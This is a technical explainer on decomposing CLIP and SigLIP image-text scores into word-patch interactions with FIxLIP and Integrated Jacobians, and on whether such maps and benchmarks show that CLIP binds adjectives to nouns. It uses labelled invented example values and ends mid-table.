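Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here the question is whether "dog" lowers the frisbee region's contribution to the score, and whether it does so because the word doesn't match the region.

One could first recompute the COCO cross-attributions with several image references, such as black, grey and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and with different neutral captions. A negative value that turns positive with another reasonable reference is not good evidence of a penalty. One could then compute the tables for the plain dot product, without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. In the dog and frisbee example, this turns both negative cells into zeros. CLIP also rescales vectors inside its encoders, so this second check would remove only part of the competition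 between words.

The values that stay negative need a test on actual inputs, such as the four-score check suggested for the racket and the tennis court. Here an image editor could replace the frisbee with grass, and a neutral word such as "thing" could replace "dog" in the caption. With invented scores, the four combinations might be:

| | Frisbee in the picture | Grass instead | Contribution of the frisbee |
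|---|---|---|---|
| Caption with "dog" | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Caption with "thing" | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The frisbee adds 0.03 less when the caption contains "dog", so the interaction is negative, as in the table. An interaction near zero would suggest that the negative cell came from the reference. Grass is only one possible replacement, so the test should use several backgrounds.

Even a negative interaction could come from competition for length. One could test this with photographs of a dog next to an object that the caption doesn't mention, replacing that object with others of similar size. If competition is the only cause, the drop in the match with "dog" should depend mainly on how much each object changes the image embedding's length. If some objects lower the match much more than others that change the length by the same amount, that would be better evidence of a learned penalty.

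## A second decomposition: masking words and patches in FIxLIP

The checks suggested for the tennis court and the frisbee each compare four scores, with and without a word and with and without part of the picture. FIxLIP, which Baniecki and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, makes this kind of comparison for every pair of features. Like InteractionLIME, it hides random parts of the caption and the image, records CLIP's score each time and fits a formula to the scores, so it doesn't need access to the encoders' internals. FIxLIP's formula adds terms for single tokens and patches and for pairs within the caption or within the image.

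In their tests, Integrated Jacobians is slightly better than FIxLIP at matching words to objects but much worse at predicting how the score changes when parts of the input are removed. The two results are compatible because the methods' explanations are designed to reproduce different things.

### The algorithm

FIxLIP works in four steps:

1. Decide at random, for each token and each patch separately, whether it stays visible. The probability of staying visible is *p*.
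2. Hide the rest and let CLIP score what remains.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the formula that best predicts the recorded scores.

Baniecki and colleagues hide a token by masking it in the text encoder's attention, so no other position can use it. They leave the start marker, end marker and padding unchanged. They hide a patch by setting it to zero after CLIP's usual rescaling of pixel values, which is equivalent to filling it with an average colour.

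If *M* is the set of visible tokens and patches and ν(*M*) is CLIP's score for them, the formula is

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

The constant *e*₀ is the predicted score when everything is hidden. Each *e*ᵢ is the main effect of one token or patch, and each *e*₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ is the interaction of a pair. A cross-modal interaction links a word and a patch, while an intra-modal one links two words or two patches. The fit is a weighted least-squares regression, which minimizes

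$$\sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\big(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\big)^2$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and patches and |*M*| is the number that are visible. The weight of each mask is the probability of drawing it, so random sampling takes care of the weighting.

With one word and one patch, there are only four masks. Take the invented scores for caption 1 from the earlier example, and treat its caption as one word and its photograph as one patch:

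| Visible | Score | Prediction of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | *e*₀ |
| Patch | 0.20 | *e*₀ + *e*(patch) |
| Word | 0.18 | *e*₀ + *e*(word) |
| Both | 0.30 | *e*₀ + *e*(patch) + *e*(word) + *e*(pair) |

Four scores determine four unknowns, so the fit is exact. The constant is 0.22, the patch's main effect is −0.02, the word's is −0.04 and the interaction is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.14. FIxLIP reports all four terms, which are the same as before, whereas integrated Jacobians would report only the interaction.

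With more features, the formula can't match every score, and the interaction becomes an average. For each pair *i* and *j*, the best fit gives

$$e_{\{i,j\}} = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\nu(T\cup\{i,j\}) - \nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T\cup\{j\}) + \nu(T)\big]$$

Here *T* is a random selection of the other tokens and patches, each visible with probability *p*. This is the same four-score difference as before, but for one word and one patch, and averaged over random choices of *T*. The average is called the weighted Banzhaf interaction, after John Banzhaf, who analysed weighted voting in the 1960s by measuring each voter's influence across all possible coalitions.

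Shapley interactions use the same differences with different weights. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that, for a single feature, the Banzhaf value gives every selection of the other features equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every selection size equal total weight. Nearly empty inputs therefore count for much more in a Shapley value than in a Banzhaf value, because the few inputs of each such size together get as much weight as the many half-full ones. Baniecki and colleagues also ran FIxLIP with Shapley interactions.

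### What the visibility probability changes

A small *p* hides most of the input, which can make the picture unrecognizable and the caption ambiguous. A large *p* keeps the inputs closer to CLIP's usual inputs. With 49 patches and 20 tokens, *p* = 0.7 leaves about 48 of the 69 features visible on average, and *p* = 0.3 leaves about 21.

The choice also changes the attribution values. In the example worked by hand for Integrated Jacobians, the score of 5 was the sum of *a*₁*b*₁ = 3 and *a*₁*a*₂*b*₂ = 2. With references of zero, hiding any factor of a product makes the whole product zero. The interaction between *a*₁ and *b*₂ is then 2 if *a*₂ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, which averages to 2*p*.

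| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ with *b*₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *a*₁ with *b*₂ | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| *a*₂ with *b*₂ | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| *a*₁ with *a*₂ | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Total, with main effects and constant | 4.31 | 4.75 | 4.95 |

At *p* = 0.5, FIxLIP gives pairs from different inputs exactly the same values as Integrated Jacobians, but the two methods don't always agree. If three features of *a* were multiplied with one of *b*, Integrated Jacobians would give each pair a third of the product, and FIxLIP would give each a quarter.

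The last row shows that FIxLIP with Banzhaf interactions is not complete. Its terms add up to the formula's prediction for the full input, which can differ from the actual score. The standard Shapley version of the fit removes this error by requiring an exact match when all words and patches are visible and when all are masked.

### Two million scores from four thousand encodings

Reliable averages require many scores, which a dual encoder can produce with little computation. Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, FIxLIP can draw *m* masked images and *m* masked captions, encode each once and compare every image with every caption. This yields *m*² scores from 2*m* encodings. Separate encoding also saves computation in Integrated Jacobians.

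Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores for each explanation and divided the masks between images and captions according to the number of patches and tokens. For 49 patches and 20 tokens, this gives roughly 3,550 masked images and 590 masked captions, or about 4,140 encodings. Scoring 2.1 million separate pairs would take over four million encodings.

Combining masks across the two inputs requires the text masks to be independent of the image masks. Banzhaf weights allow this because each token and patch is made visible independently of the others. Baniecki and colleagues don't know whether Shapley weights can be separated this way, so they computed the Shapley version from 131,072 separately drawn pairs, which took about as long as the Banzhaf version. In a timing test on another model, combining masks made the scoring over 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5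 times faster.

Two million scores that share 4,140 encodings contain less information than two million independent ones. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the shared masks don't bias the estimate of the formula's error, but they guarantee much less about the estimate's precision. In the example with 69 features, they guarantee only that it is at least as precise as an estimate from about 500 independent scores, although it may be far more precise.

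### 25,425 pairs and how to reduce them

The number of pairwise interactions to estimate grows with the square of the input's length. A CLIP model with 196 image patches and a 30-token caption has 226 features and 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these pairs link a word with a patch. Another 19,110, about three quarters of the total, link two patches, and the remaining 435 link two words.

For such models, FIxLIP by default first computes a first-order attribution, which takes little compute. It then keeps the 72 tokens and patches with the largest absolute values and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. With the sizes above, its rule for dividing the 72 places between tokens and patches keeps 10 tokens and 62 patches.

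This filter can discard the interactions that a second-order method is meant to find. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the first-order value of a feature is its main effect plus *p* times the sum of its interactions. If a patch matches "dog" with an interaction of 0.10 and counts against "frisbee" with one of −0.10, the two sum to zero. Unless the patch also has a large main effect, the filter drops it and both interactions disappear from the explanation.

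The alternative is to keep all the features but fit only the 5,880 cross-modal interactions. Baniecki and colleagues do this for the larger models in their object-matching test. FIxLIP then leaves out the intra-modal terms too.

### Four pictures in a grid

Baniecki and colleagues designed a harder test than the one with boxes. It penalizes a method that highlights every object for every word. They combined four ImageNet pictures of different objects, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image. The prompt names between one and four of the objects, and each word should match only its own picture. They used ten combinations of classes with 50 images each, or 500 inputs for each number of named objects.

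Their measure, pointing game recognition, counts a positive value as correct if it links a word to its own picture. Unlike Point Game Energy, it also counts a negative value as correct if it links a word to one of the other pictures. The score is the share of the table's total absolute value that is correct. Take these invented sums for a prompt with two words:

| | Cat | Banana | Tractor | Ball |
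|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| "banana" | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The absolute values add up to 0.20. The wrong ones are the 0.01 between "cat" and the ball and the 0.02 between "banana" and the tractor, so the score is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85.

The results for ViT-B/32, the CLIP version with 49 patches, were:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
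|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's score declines mostly because a first-order method has only one heatmap for the whole prompt, which is the limit shown in the tables for "dog" and "frisbee", and not because the heatmap gets worse as the prompt gets longer. Suppose the method assigns the same map to every word, and the map has only positive values, all on the named objects. With two objects, half of each word's heat lies on the wrong one, so the best possible score is 1/2. With three objects it is 1/3, and with four it is 1/4. Grad-ECLIP follows this pattern closely, although its 0.28 is slightly above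 1/4, so the actual calculation must be a little different.

Among the second-order methods, Integrated Jacobians scores lower than FIxLIP with one object and higher with two or more. On ViT-B/16, it again leads with four objects, at 0.87 against 0.81 for the best version of FIxLIP. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this lead to the method's specialization in cross-modal interactions.

Its lead may also depend on how the measure treats negative values. Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random baseline. A table of equal positive values would get that score, since a quarter of the image belongs to each word. Values with random signs would score 0.5 on average, and a table of equal negative values would score 0.75, because three quarters of the image doesn't belong to the word. A method can therefore score higher by having more negative values, even if they come from the reference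 or from the division by embedding length. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately would show how much this matters.

The grid is also an easy case. Its objects come from different photographs and never overlap, and the prompts contain only object names. It has none of the familiar scenes, such as a racket on a tennis court, that caused half of the failures in the box test.

### Predicting the score of a masked input

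Baniecki and colleagues then tested how well each method predicts CLIP's score when words and patches are masked together. They used 1,000 COCO pairs that the models scored especially highly, so the results may not hold for weak matches.

The insertion and deletion test extends the one that Moeller and colleagues ran. For each number of visible features, the test uses FIxLIP's formula to find the sets with the highest and lowest predicted scores. CLIP then scores both sets, and the measure is the sum of the differences between their scores. A first-order method can only add features in a fixed order. With interactions, the best set of ten features need not contain the best set of five, because a word may be worth keeping only together with the patches it matches.

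FIxLIP clearly beat Grad-ECLIP and Integrated Jacobians on this test. It also found features whose removal raises the score above the original input's.
*p* = 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and *p* = 0.3 worked better when more was missing.

The other measure, *p*-faithfulness correlation, applies 1,000 random masks to each input and compares the ranking of CLIP's scores with the ranking an explanation predicts. The competing methods reached correlations of about 0.5, and FIxLIP did better. Its advantage depends partly on the masks used in the test, because for each value of *p* tested, the version of FIxLIP fitted with that value did best. The version fitted at *p* = 0.7 did much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than the version fitted at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7, which supports fitting on inputs that are mostly intact.

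Integrated Jacobians, which the preprint calls XCLIP and the published paper exCLIP, is missing from the deletion results for ViT-B/16. Its code ran out of memory on captions of more than 24 tokens, probably because it builds a huge table of all feature pairs. The calculation doesn't need that table, so this looks like a limit of the software, not the method.

### What should a faithful decomposition reproduce?

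Baniecki and colleagues think Integrated Jacobians does poorly on masked inputs because it leaves out main effects and intra-modal interactions. This is plausible. If a patch raises the score for almost any caption, its cells in the table don't include that contribution, so the patch will be removed too early in a ranking based on the table. The test also ranks words and patches together, so leaving out main effects can distort the choice between removing a word and removing a patch.

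But the tests are better suited to FIxLIP. It chooses its coefficients to minimize the squared error on randomly masked inputs, and *p*-faithfulness correlation measures how well it ranks other inputs masked in the same way. Integrated Jacobians isn't fitted to masked inputs. It also measures changes from a black image and padding tokens, while the test replaces patches with an average colour and switches tokens off, so its attributions could be perfectly accurate for its own baseline and still score poorly.

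The example with a score of 5 shows how the two aims lead to different results. It has four features and therefore 16 masks. Each masked score can be predicted from the table of Integrated Jacobians by adding up the cells whose two features are both visible. The prediction is exact for 12 masks, including the full input. It is off by 1 for the other four, because the table assigns *a*₁ or *a*₂ half of a product that needs both. FIxLIP with *p* = 0.5 is off by 0.25 for every mask, including the full input.

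| | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the full input | 0 | 0.25 |
| Masks predicted exactly | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

FIxLIP has a quarter of the mean squared error of Integrated Jacobians, the lowest possible for a formula with the same terms. Integrated Jacobians is better here for dividing the score of the actual input without a remainder. To reduce its average error, FIxLIP gives *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂ main effects of −0.5 each, although none of these features changes the score on its own. So a main effect in FIxLIP can reflect what a word or patch contributes on its own, but it can also correct for interactions of three or more features, which the formula has no terms for.

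One could test Baniecki and colleagues' explanation directly by adding the missing main effects to the Integrated Jacobians table and repeating the deletion test. Integrated Jacobians already has the quantities needed to calculate them. The main effect is *u*ₚ · *h*₀ for patch *p*, which is the patch's match with the empty caption, and *g*₀ · *v*ₜ for token *t*. If adding these values brought Integrated Jacobians close to FIxLIP, the missing main effects would explain most of the gap. If not, the intra-modal interactions or the fitting to masked inputs would be the more likely reason. Baniecki and colleagues don't report such a test.

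The objection that masked inputs are unlike CLIP's training data also applies to these tests. Raising *p* reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer test would use realistic changes that neither method has been fitted to, such as replacing an object in the image using an image editor, or replacing a noun in the caption while keeping it grammatical.

The earlier evidence for Integrated Jacobians still holds, including its good results when only patches are deleted. The method seems to lack a common scale for words and patches, which matters for predicting the score under arbitrary masks but much less for finding the patches that match a given word. Integrated Jacobians does well on the grid and the boxes, which are better tests of that matching than masking is. FIxLIP is the better choice for finding which combination of words and patches keeps the score high.

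### SigLIP-2 and the word "doll"

FIxLIP needs only a model's scores, so it works on other dual encoders without new code for their internal layers. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the grid test with FIxLIP on SigLIP and SigLIP-2, two newer families of image-text encoders.

| Model | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
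| SigLIP-2, ViT-B/32 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP-2, ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP-2, ViT-L/16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than they explain CLIP. But the grid test measures whether words match the right pictures, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model, so a higher score could equally mean that SigLIP-2 is better at matching words to pictures.

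The ViT-B/32 comparison is also uneven because the two models divide the image differently. CLIP uses 7 by 7 patches, so if the four pictures are the same size, the borders between them run through the middle row and column, and 13 of the 49 patches show parts of more than one picture. SigLIP-2 takes slightly larger images and uses 8 by 8 patches, which fit the four pictures exactly. At ViT-B/16, both models use 14 by 14 patches, which also fit. SigLIP-2 still leads there by 5 to 7 points, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than it appears in the first two rows.

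The set of prompts was also smaller, because Baniecki and colleagues left out those containing "goldfish" or "ipod", which SigLIP's tokenizer splits into several tokens. Only three of the ten combinations still have four objects once these two are excluded.

Individual explanations can reveal matches that box tests don't cover. In one photograph, the strongest interaction links the caption token "doll" to a patch showing the word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues say the model may be "right for the wrong reasons". CLIP apparently matches the spelling of the word as well as what it refers to. An ordinary heatmap might also highlight the lettering, but it wouldn't show which caption word was responsible.

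Main effects and interactions need to be read separately, because a word can match the right region and still make the whole caption a worse match. In another example, the picture contains an elephant and a small white bird, and the caption mentions both. FIxLIP correctly links "white" and "bird" to the patch with the bird, but the main effect of "bird" is negative, and removing the word might even raise the score.

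### Extensions from 2026

Three papers from 2026, each with at least one of FIxLIP's developers among its authors, change different parts of the method.

Thies and colleagues replace FIxLIP's regression with ProxySHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to predict CLIP's scores from the masks and then calculates the trees' interactions exactly. Unlike a formula with only pairs, trees can represent combinations of many features. On 200 COCO pairs, ProxySHAP did better than the original regression on the insertion and deletion test, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. This makes FIxLIP more practical, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the test again uses masked inputs.

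*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) treats groups of tokens as single features. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for medical images, and its tokenizer may split "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding only "dle" would leave "sad", which has an unrelated meaning. The method therefore uses a grammatical parser to group such pieces, as well as words that belong together, and hides or shows each group as a whole.

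Grouping need not change what FIxLIP estimates. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar prove in *Faith-Shap* (2022) that the Banzhaf index at *p* = 0.5 is the only index that meets four conditions, including generalized 2-efficiency. Under this condition, when two features are merged, the merged feature's interaction with any third feature is the sum of the two original interactions. In an exact calculation at *p* = 0.5, the interaction between the group "saddle" and a patch would therefore equal the sum of the patch's interactions with "sad" and "dle". Grouping would then help by reducing the number of coefficients, so that they can be estimated more accurately from the same number of masks. At other values of *p*, the group's interaction can differ from the sum.

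The results only partly fit this. On short captions, grouping raised the insertion and deletion score from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain next to standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, where fewer coefficients should help most, ungrouped tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that single tokens pick up the model's scattered attention to background noise. But if the model does use those words, an explanation that includes them is more faithful, even if a doctor would find it harder to read.

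In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) decompose first-order heatmaps instead of the score. They compute a Grad-ECLIP heatmap for many versions of a caption, each with different words hidden, and measure how much each word changes the heat on each patch. This makes the workaround of deleting "dog" from a caption and comparing heatmaps more systematic. The differences from that workaround generally didn't add up to the original heatmap, so they use Shapley weights to average each word's effect over many selections of the other words. The averaged effects, together with what remains when the other words are hidden, add up exactly to the original heatmap.

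Their values have a direction, since the effect of "black" on the attribution of "dog" can differ from the effect of "dog" on the attribution of "black", whereas FIxLIP gives each such pair a single number. The new method also inherits the weaknesses of the map it starts from. If Grad-ECLIP highlights the wrong patches, dividing the heatmap's values among the words will explain the heatmap correctly but not CLIP's score.

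## Attributes and relations: can pairwise maps show which adjective belongs to which noun?

The large tests of word-region attributions in CLIP all concern nouns. Moeller and colleagues selected the words that name an object, and Baniecki and colleagues built their grid prompts from object names. No published study seems to have measured how Integrated Jacobians or FIxLIP handles adjectives or prepositions across a dataset, and there are only single examples, such as the link between "white" and the patch showing the white bird.

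There is little direct evidence on binding, which means representing which attribute or role belongs to which object, not only that they all occur. A map can match "red" to the red object even if the model has not linked "red" to that object's noun.

### Maps for single attribute words

The closest measurements come from first-order maps. Zhao and colleagues took 50 images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured shapes. They gave CLIP short texts such as "red object" or "left object" and compared the Grad-ECLIP map with the outlines of the objects that fit the text.

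| Type of attribute | Cosine similarity between the map and the correct objects |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.58 |
| Size | 0.46 |
| Location | 0.28 |

The similarity also depends on how much of the picture the correct objects cover, so the exact gaps mean little. But another check also suggests that location words have almost no effect on the maps. Adding "left" to "sphere" didn't bring the map any closer to the sphere on the left.

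Wrong adjectives also have surprisingly little effect. When none of the horses in a photograph are white, the map for "white horse" still falls on them. CLIP's scores for these mismatched phrases were usually close to its scores for the noun alone.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses Grad-CAM, an older kind of gradient heatmap, and finds that the map for "a green circle" falls on the green circle. This doesn't require binding "green" to "circle", because the sum of a map of green things and a map of circles would also be brightest where the two overlap.

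### Right regions, wrong caption

Suppose an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere. One caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the other is "a blue cube and a red sphere". Both contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can give both the same table (with invented values):

| | Red cube | Blue sphere | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "cube" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
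| "blue" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "sphere" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

A pointing game would give this table a perfect score for both captions, although one is false. In the false caption, "red" describes the sphere, but its map still falls on the cube because the cube is the red object in the picture. The table is good evidence that the model can find red things and cubes, but not that it binds each adjective to the right noun.

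### Fitting a triple into pairs

Binding is an interaction between an adjective, a noun and a region. Integrated Jacobians scores only pairs, so it has to divide this three-way interaction among them, as it did with the product of three features in the worked example.

Suppose another model adds 0.06 to the score whenever a whole phrase fits a region. If this bonus is a simple product and the references are zero, Integrated Jacobians assigns half of it to each word. For the true caption, "red" gets 0.08 and "cube" gets 0.13 on the cube's region, "blue" and "sphere" get 0.08 and 0.13 respectively on the sphere's region, and the score is 0.42. In the false caption neither phrase fits a region, so the values and the score are the same as in the table above.

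Pairwise attributions can therefore capture part of the binding between adjective and noun. But a value of 0.08 for "red" could equally come from a strong match with red patches that doesn't depend on the noun, so one table isn't enough to tell whether the value reflects binding.

Because of the bonus, FIxLIP with *p* = 0.5 also gives 0.03 to the pair "red" and "cube" within the caption. This clue is lost when FIxLIP fits only cross-modal interactions, as it did for the larger models in the grid test. Adding a term for every combination of two words and a patch would require 85,260 terms for a 30-token caption and 196 patches. But for one phrase and one region, the term can be calculated from eight scores, one for each combination of "red", "cube" and the region being present or replaced.

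Relations are harder still. "The cube behind the sphere" involves two nouns, a preposition and two regions. If a model added 0.06 only when all five fit, Integrated Jacobians would spread it over six word-region cells at 0.01 each, which would be easy to miss.

The hidden layers also affect which row shows the binding. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so "cube" can carry information about "red" but not the reverse. Much of the binding may therefore appear in the rows for "cube" and the end marker rather than in the row for "red".

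*TIE* (2026), a paper on image generation, finds that the final token vectors in CLIP's text encoder don't clearly separate adjective-noun pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. First-layer attention between the two words separated the pairs with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But words that belong together also tend to be close together, and among pairs the same distance apart, the AUC was only 0.63.

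### Comparing maps across captions

The swap example suggests computing the table for the same image with both captions and comparing the two maps for "red". If the map doesn't change, it is no evidence of binding. The comparison should also include the rows for the nouns and the end marker, because the text encoder may store the phrase there.

One control is essential. "Red" is the second word of the true caption and the sixth word of the false one, and its position alone could change its map. The caption "a blue sphere and a red cube" also has "red" in sixth place, but it is true. The results might look like this:

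| Caption | "red" on the cube's region |
|---|---|
| "a red cube and a blue sphere" | 0.080 |
| "a blue sphere and a red cube" | 0.075 |
| "a blue cube and a red sphere" | 0.050 |

In this invented case, changing the word order lowers the value by only 0.005, and reassigning the colours lowers it by another 0.025. That would be good evidence that the match depends on which noun "red" describes.

*Flow-CLIP* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It maps the patches that support the true caption and those that support the false one, and shows the difference between the two captions' scores alongside. CLIP scores the false caption higher in every attribute swap displayed, but these are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

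A more elegant version would add a second image, with a blue cube and a red sphere in the same places. This image and the false caption could serve as the references for Integrated Jacobians. The table would then sum to the usual four-score difference, which is positive when the two correct image-caption pairs together score higher than the two wrong ones.

However, the individual cells would be misleading. The model that ignores word order would produce this table:

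| | Cube's region | Sphere's region |
|---|---|---|
| Second word, "red" instead of "blue" | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sixth word, "blue" instead of "red" | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The pairwise map's total is zero and the model doesn't distinguish the two captions, even though the map looks like perfect matching with a penalty for every mismatch. With these references, only the total measures whether the model binds each adjective to its noun.

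### How often CLIP chooses the swapped caption

Most of the evidence on binding comes from CLIP's choices between captions, not from its maps. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large benchmark, ARO, which is built from photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. It has 28,748 attribute cases and 23,937 relation cases. In one attribute case, the photograph shows a crouched cat and an open door, and the false caption swaps the two adjectives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cropped each photograph to the smallest box that contained both objects.

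CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of attribute cases, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP and X-VLM, two other vision-language models, reached 88% and 87%. On spatial relations, such as "behind", CLIP averaged 56%.

To explain this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets. Most models still found the right image or caption almost as often as before. CLIP's training is a similar retrieval task, so they suggest that the model can do well at it without learning word order, since a random batch rarely contains two captions with the same words but different meanings. A related theorem in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, CLIP may be unable to identify swapped captions.

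In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) questioned ARO and similar benchmarks. They tested two models that don't see the image, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. Between them, these models beat all 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 benchmark tasks. The plausibility model can reject a caption about a crouched door, for example, without seeing the photograph.

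This criticism applies mostly to high scores. A shortcut makes a test easier, so it can explain why models do well after training on similar false captions, but not why CLIP does badly. Hsieh and colleagues found that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the improvements from such training.

Hsieh and colleagues' own benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses more natural false captions, written by ChatGPT. After people removed the ones that happened to be true, the researchers balanced the set so that neither plausibility nor grammar gives away the answer. It includes 666 attribute swaps. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large CLIP model gets 62.3% of these right, compared with 61.6% of ARO's attribute cases, so CLIP's weakness doesn't depend on ARO's odd captions.

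SugarCrepe has its own biases. Some of its false captions add an object or attribute to the true one, which makes them longer. Song and colleagues found only 35 such pairs with captions of equal length, so a model could do well on these pairs by preferring the shorter caption. Length matters less for swaps, where both captions use much the same words. According to Anudeep and Poddar's *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026), *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) shows that simple rules that ignore the image rival CLIP on most benchmarks like SugarCrepe.

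A stricter design tests each pair of objects in two arrangements and requires the right answer for both, so a model that always prefers "left", for example, fails. Song and colleagues applied this rule to What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations. CLIP got both images right in only 4 of 410 pairs.

### The embeddings contain more than the score uses

CLIP might fail at swaps because its encoders don't preserve which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the final embeddings. One probe might predict a cube's colour from the image embedding alone, and another from the caption embedding alone. The test scenes combined objects and attributes in ways the probes hadn't seen in training.

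The table shows accuracy on CLEVR and on PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two sets of computer-generated animal scenes. Chance accuracy is about 0.12 for the probes (0.25 on PUG:SPAR) and 0.50 for choosing between a true and a swapped caption.

| Dataset | Image probe | Caption probe | CLIP's choice of caption | Choice after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
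| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

So both embeddings contain the binding, but CLIP's score hardly reflects it. The last column gives the results of LABCLIP, which leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and multiplies the caption embedding by a trained matrix before the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the two encoders store the binding in different directions, so a dot product can't match them.

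The probe results alone are weaker evidence than they look. Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders to recognize all attributes in a scene without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. The linear map's success is more convincing because the map corrects the actual choice between captions.

LABCLIP improves accuracy much less on real photographs. Trained on COCO, it raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attributes and from 0.62 to 0.74 on SugarCrepe's swaps. Fine-tuning the entire model on swapped captions did only slightly better, at 0.71 and 0.75. The accuracy of image probes also fell as scenes became more crowded, from about 0.9 with two objects to around 0.6 with many.

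Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make the much stronger claim that no CLIP-like embedding space can represent both basic content and attribute binding, and they offer a proof. Early in the proof, they argue that the embedding of a two-object image must be a combination of the two single-object embeddings, because this maximizes its similarity to both objects and keeps it low for all others. But their stated condition only requires objects in the image to score higher than absent ones, which an embedding can do without maximizing similarity.

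Suppose an embedding has one entry for each word and one for each phrase, such as "red cube". An image of a red cube and a blue sphere then shares six entries with the true caption, but only four with the caption that swaps the colors. Dot products can therefore separate the two captions, at least when there are few objects and attributes, and LABCLIP does so on CLEVR.

LABCLIP would also be a useful control for the caption comparison. Because its matrix *M* acts after the text encoder, a cell of the Integrated Jacobians table becomes *u*ₚ · (*M* *v*ₜ), provided that LABCLIP doesn't rescale the result. The method could then explain a model that is known to bind colours and uses the same encoders as CLIP. If reassigning the colours changed the rows of LABCLIP's table in the expected direction, the comparison would have passed a basic test. If the rows didn't change, unchanged maps in CLIP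 would be only weak evidence that CLIP fails to bind colours.

### Newer encoders and the effect of the scoring rule

Anudeep and Poddar tested CLIP and SigLIP on two benchmarks in which each case has two images and two captions. ColorSwap swaps colours, while Winoground rearranges the words of a caption in many ways. The text score is the share of cases in which both images score higher with their own caption than with the other. The group score also requires both captions to score higher with their own image. If the models scored pairs at random, the text score would be 25% and the group score about 17%.

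| Encoder | ColorSwap, text | ColorSwap, group | Winoground, text | Winoground, group |
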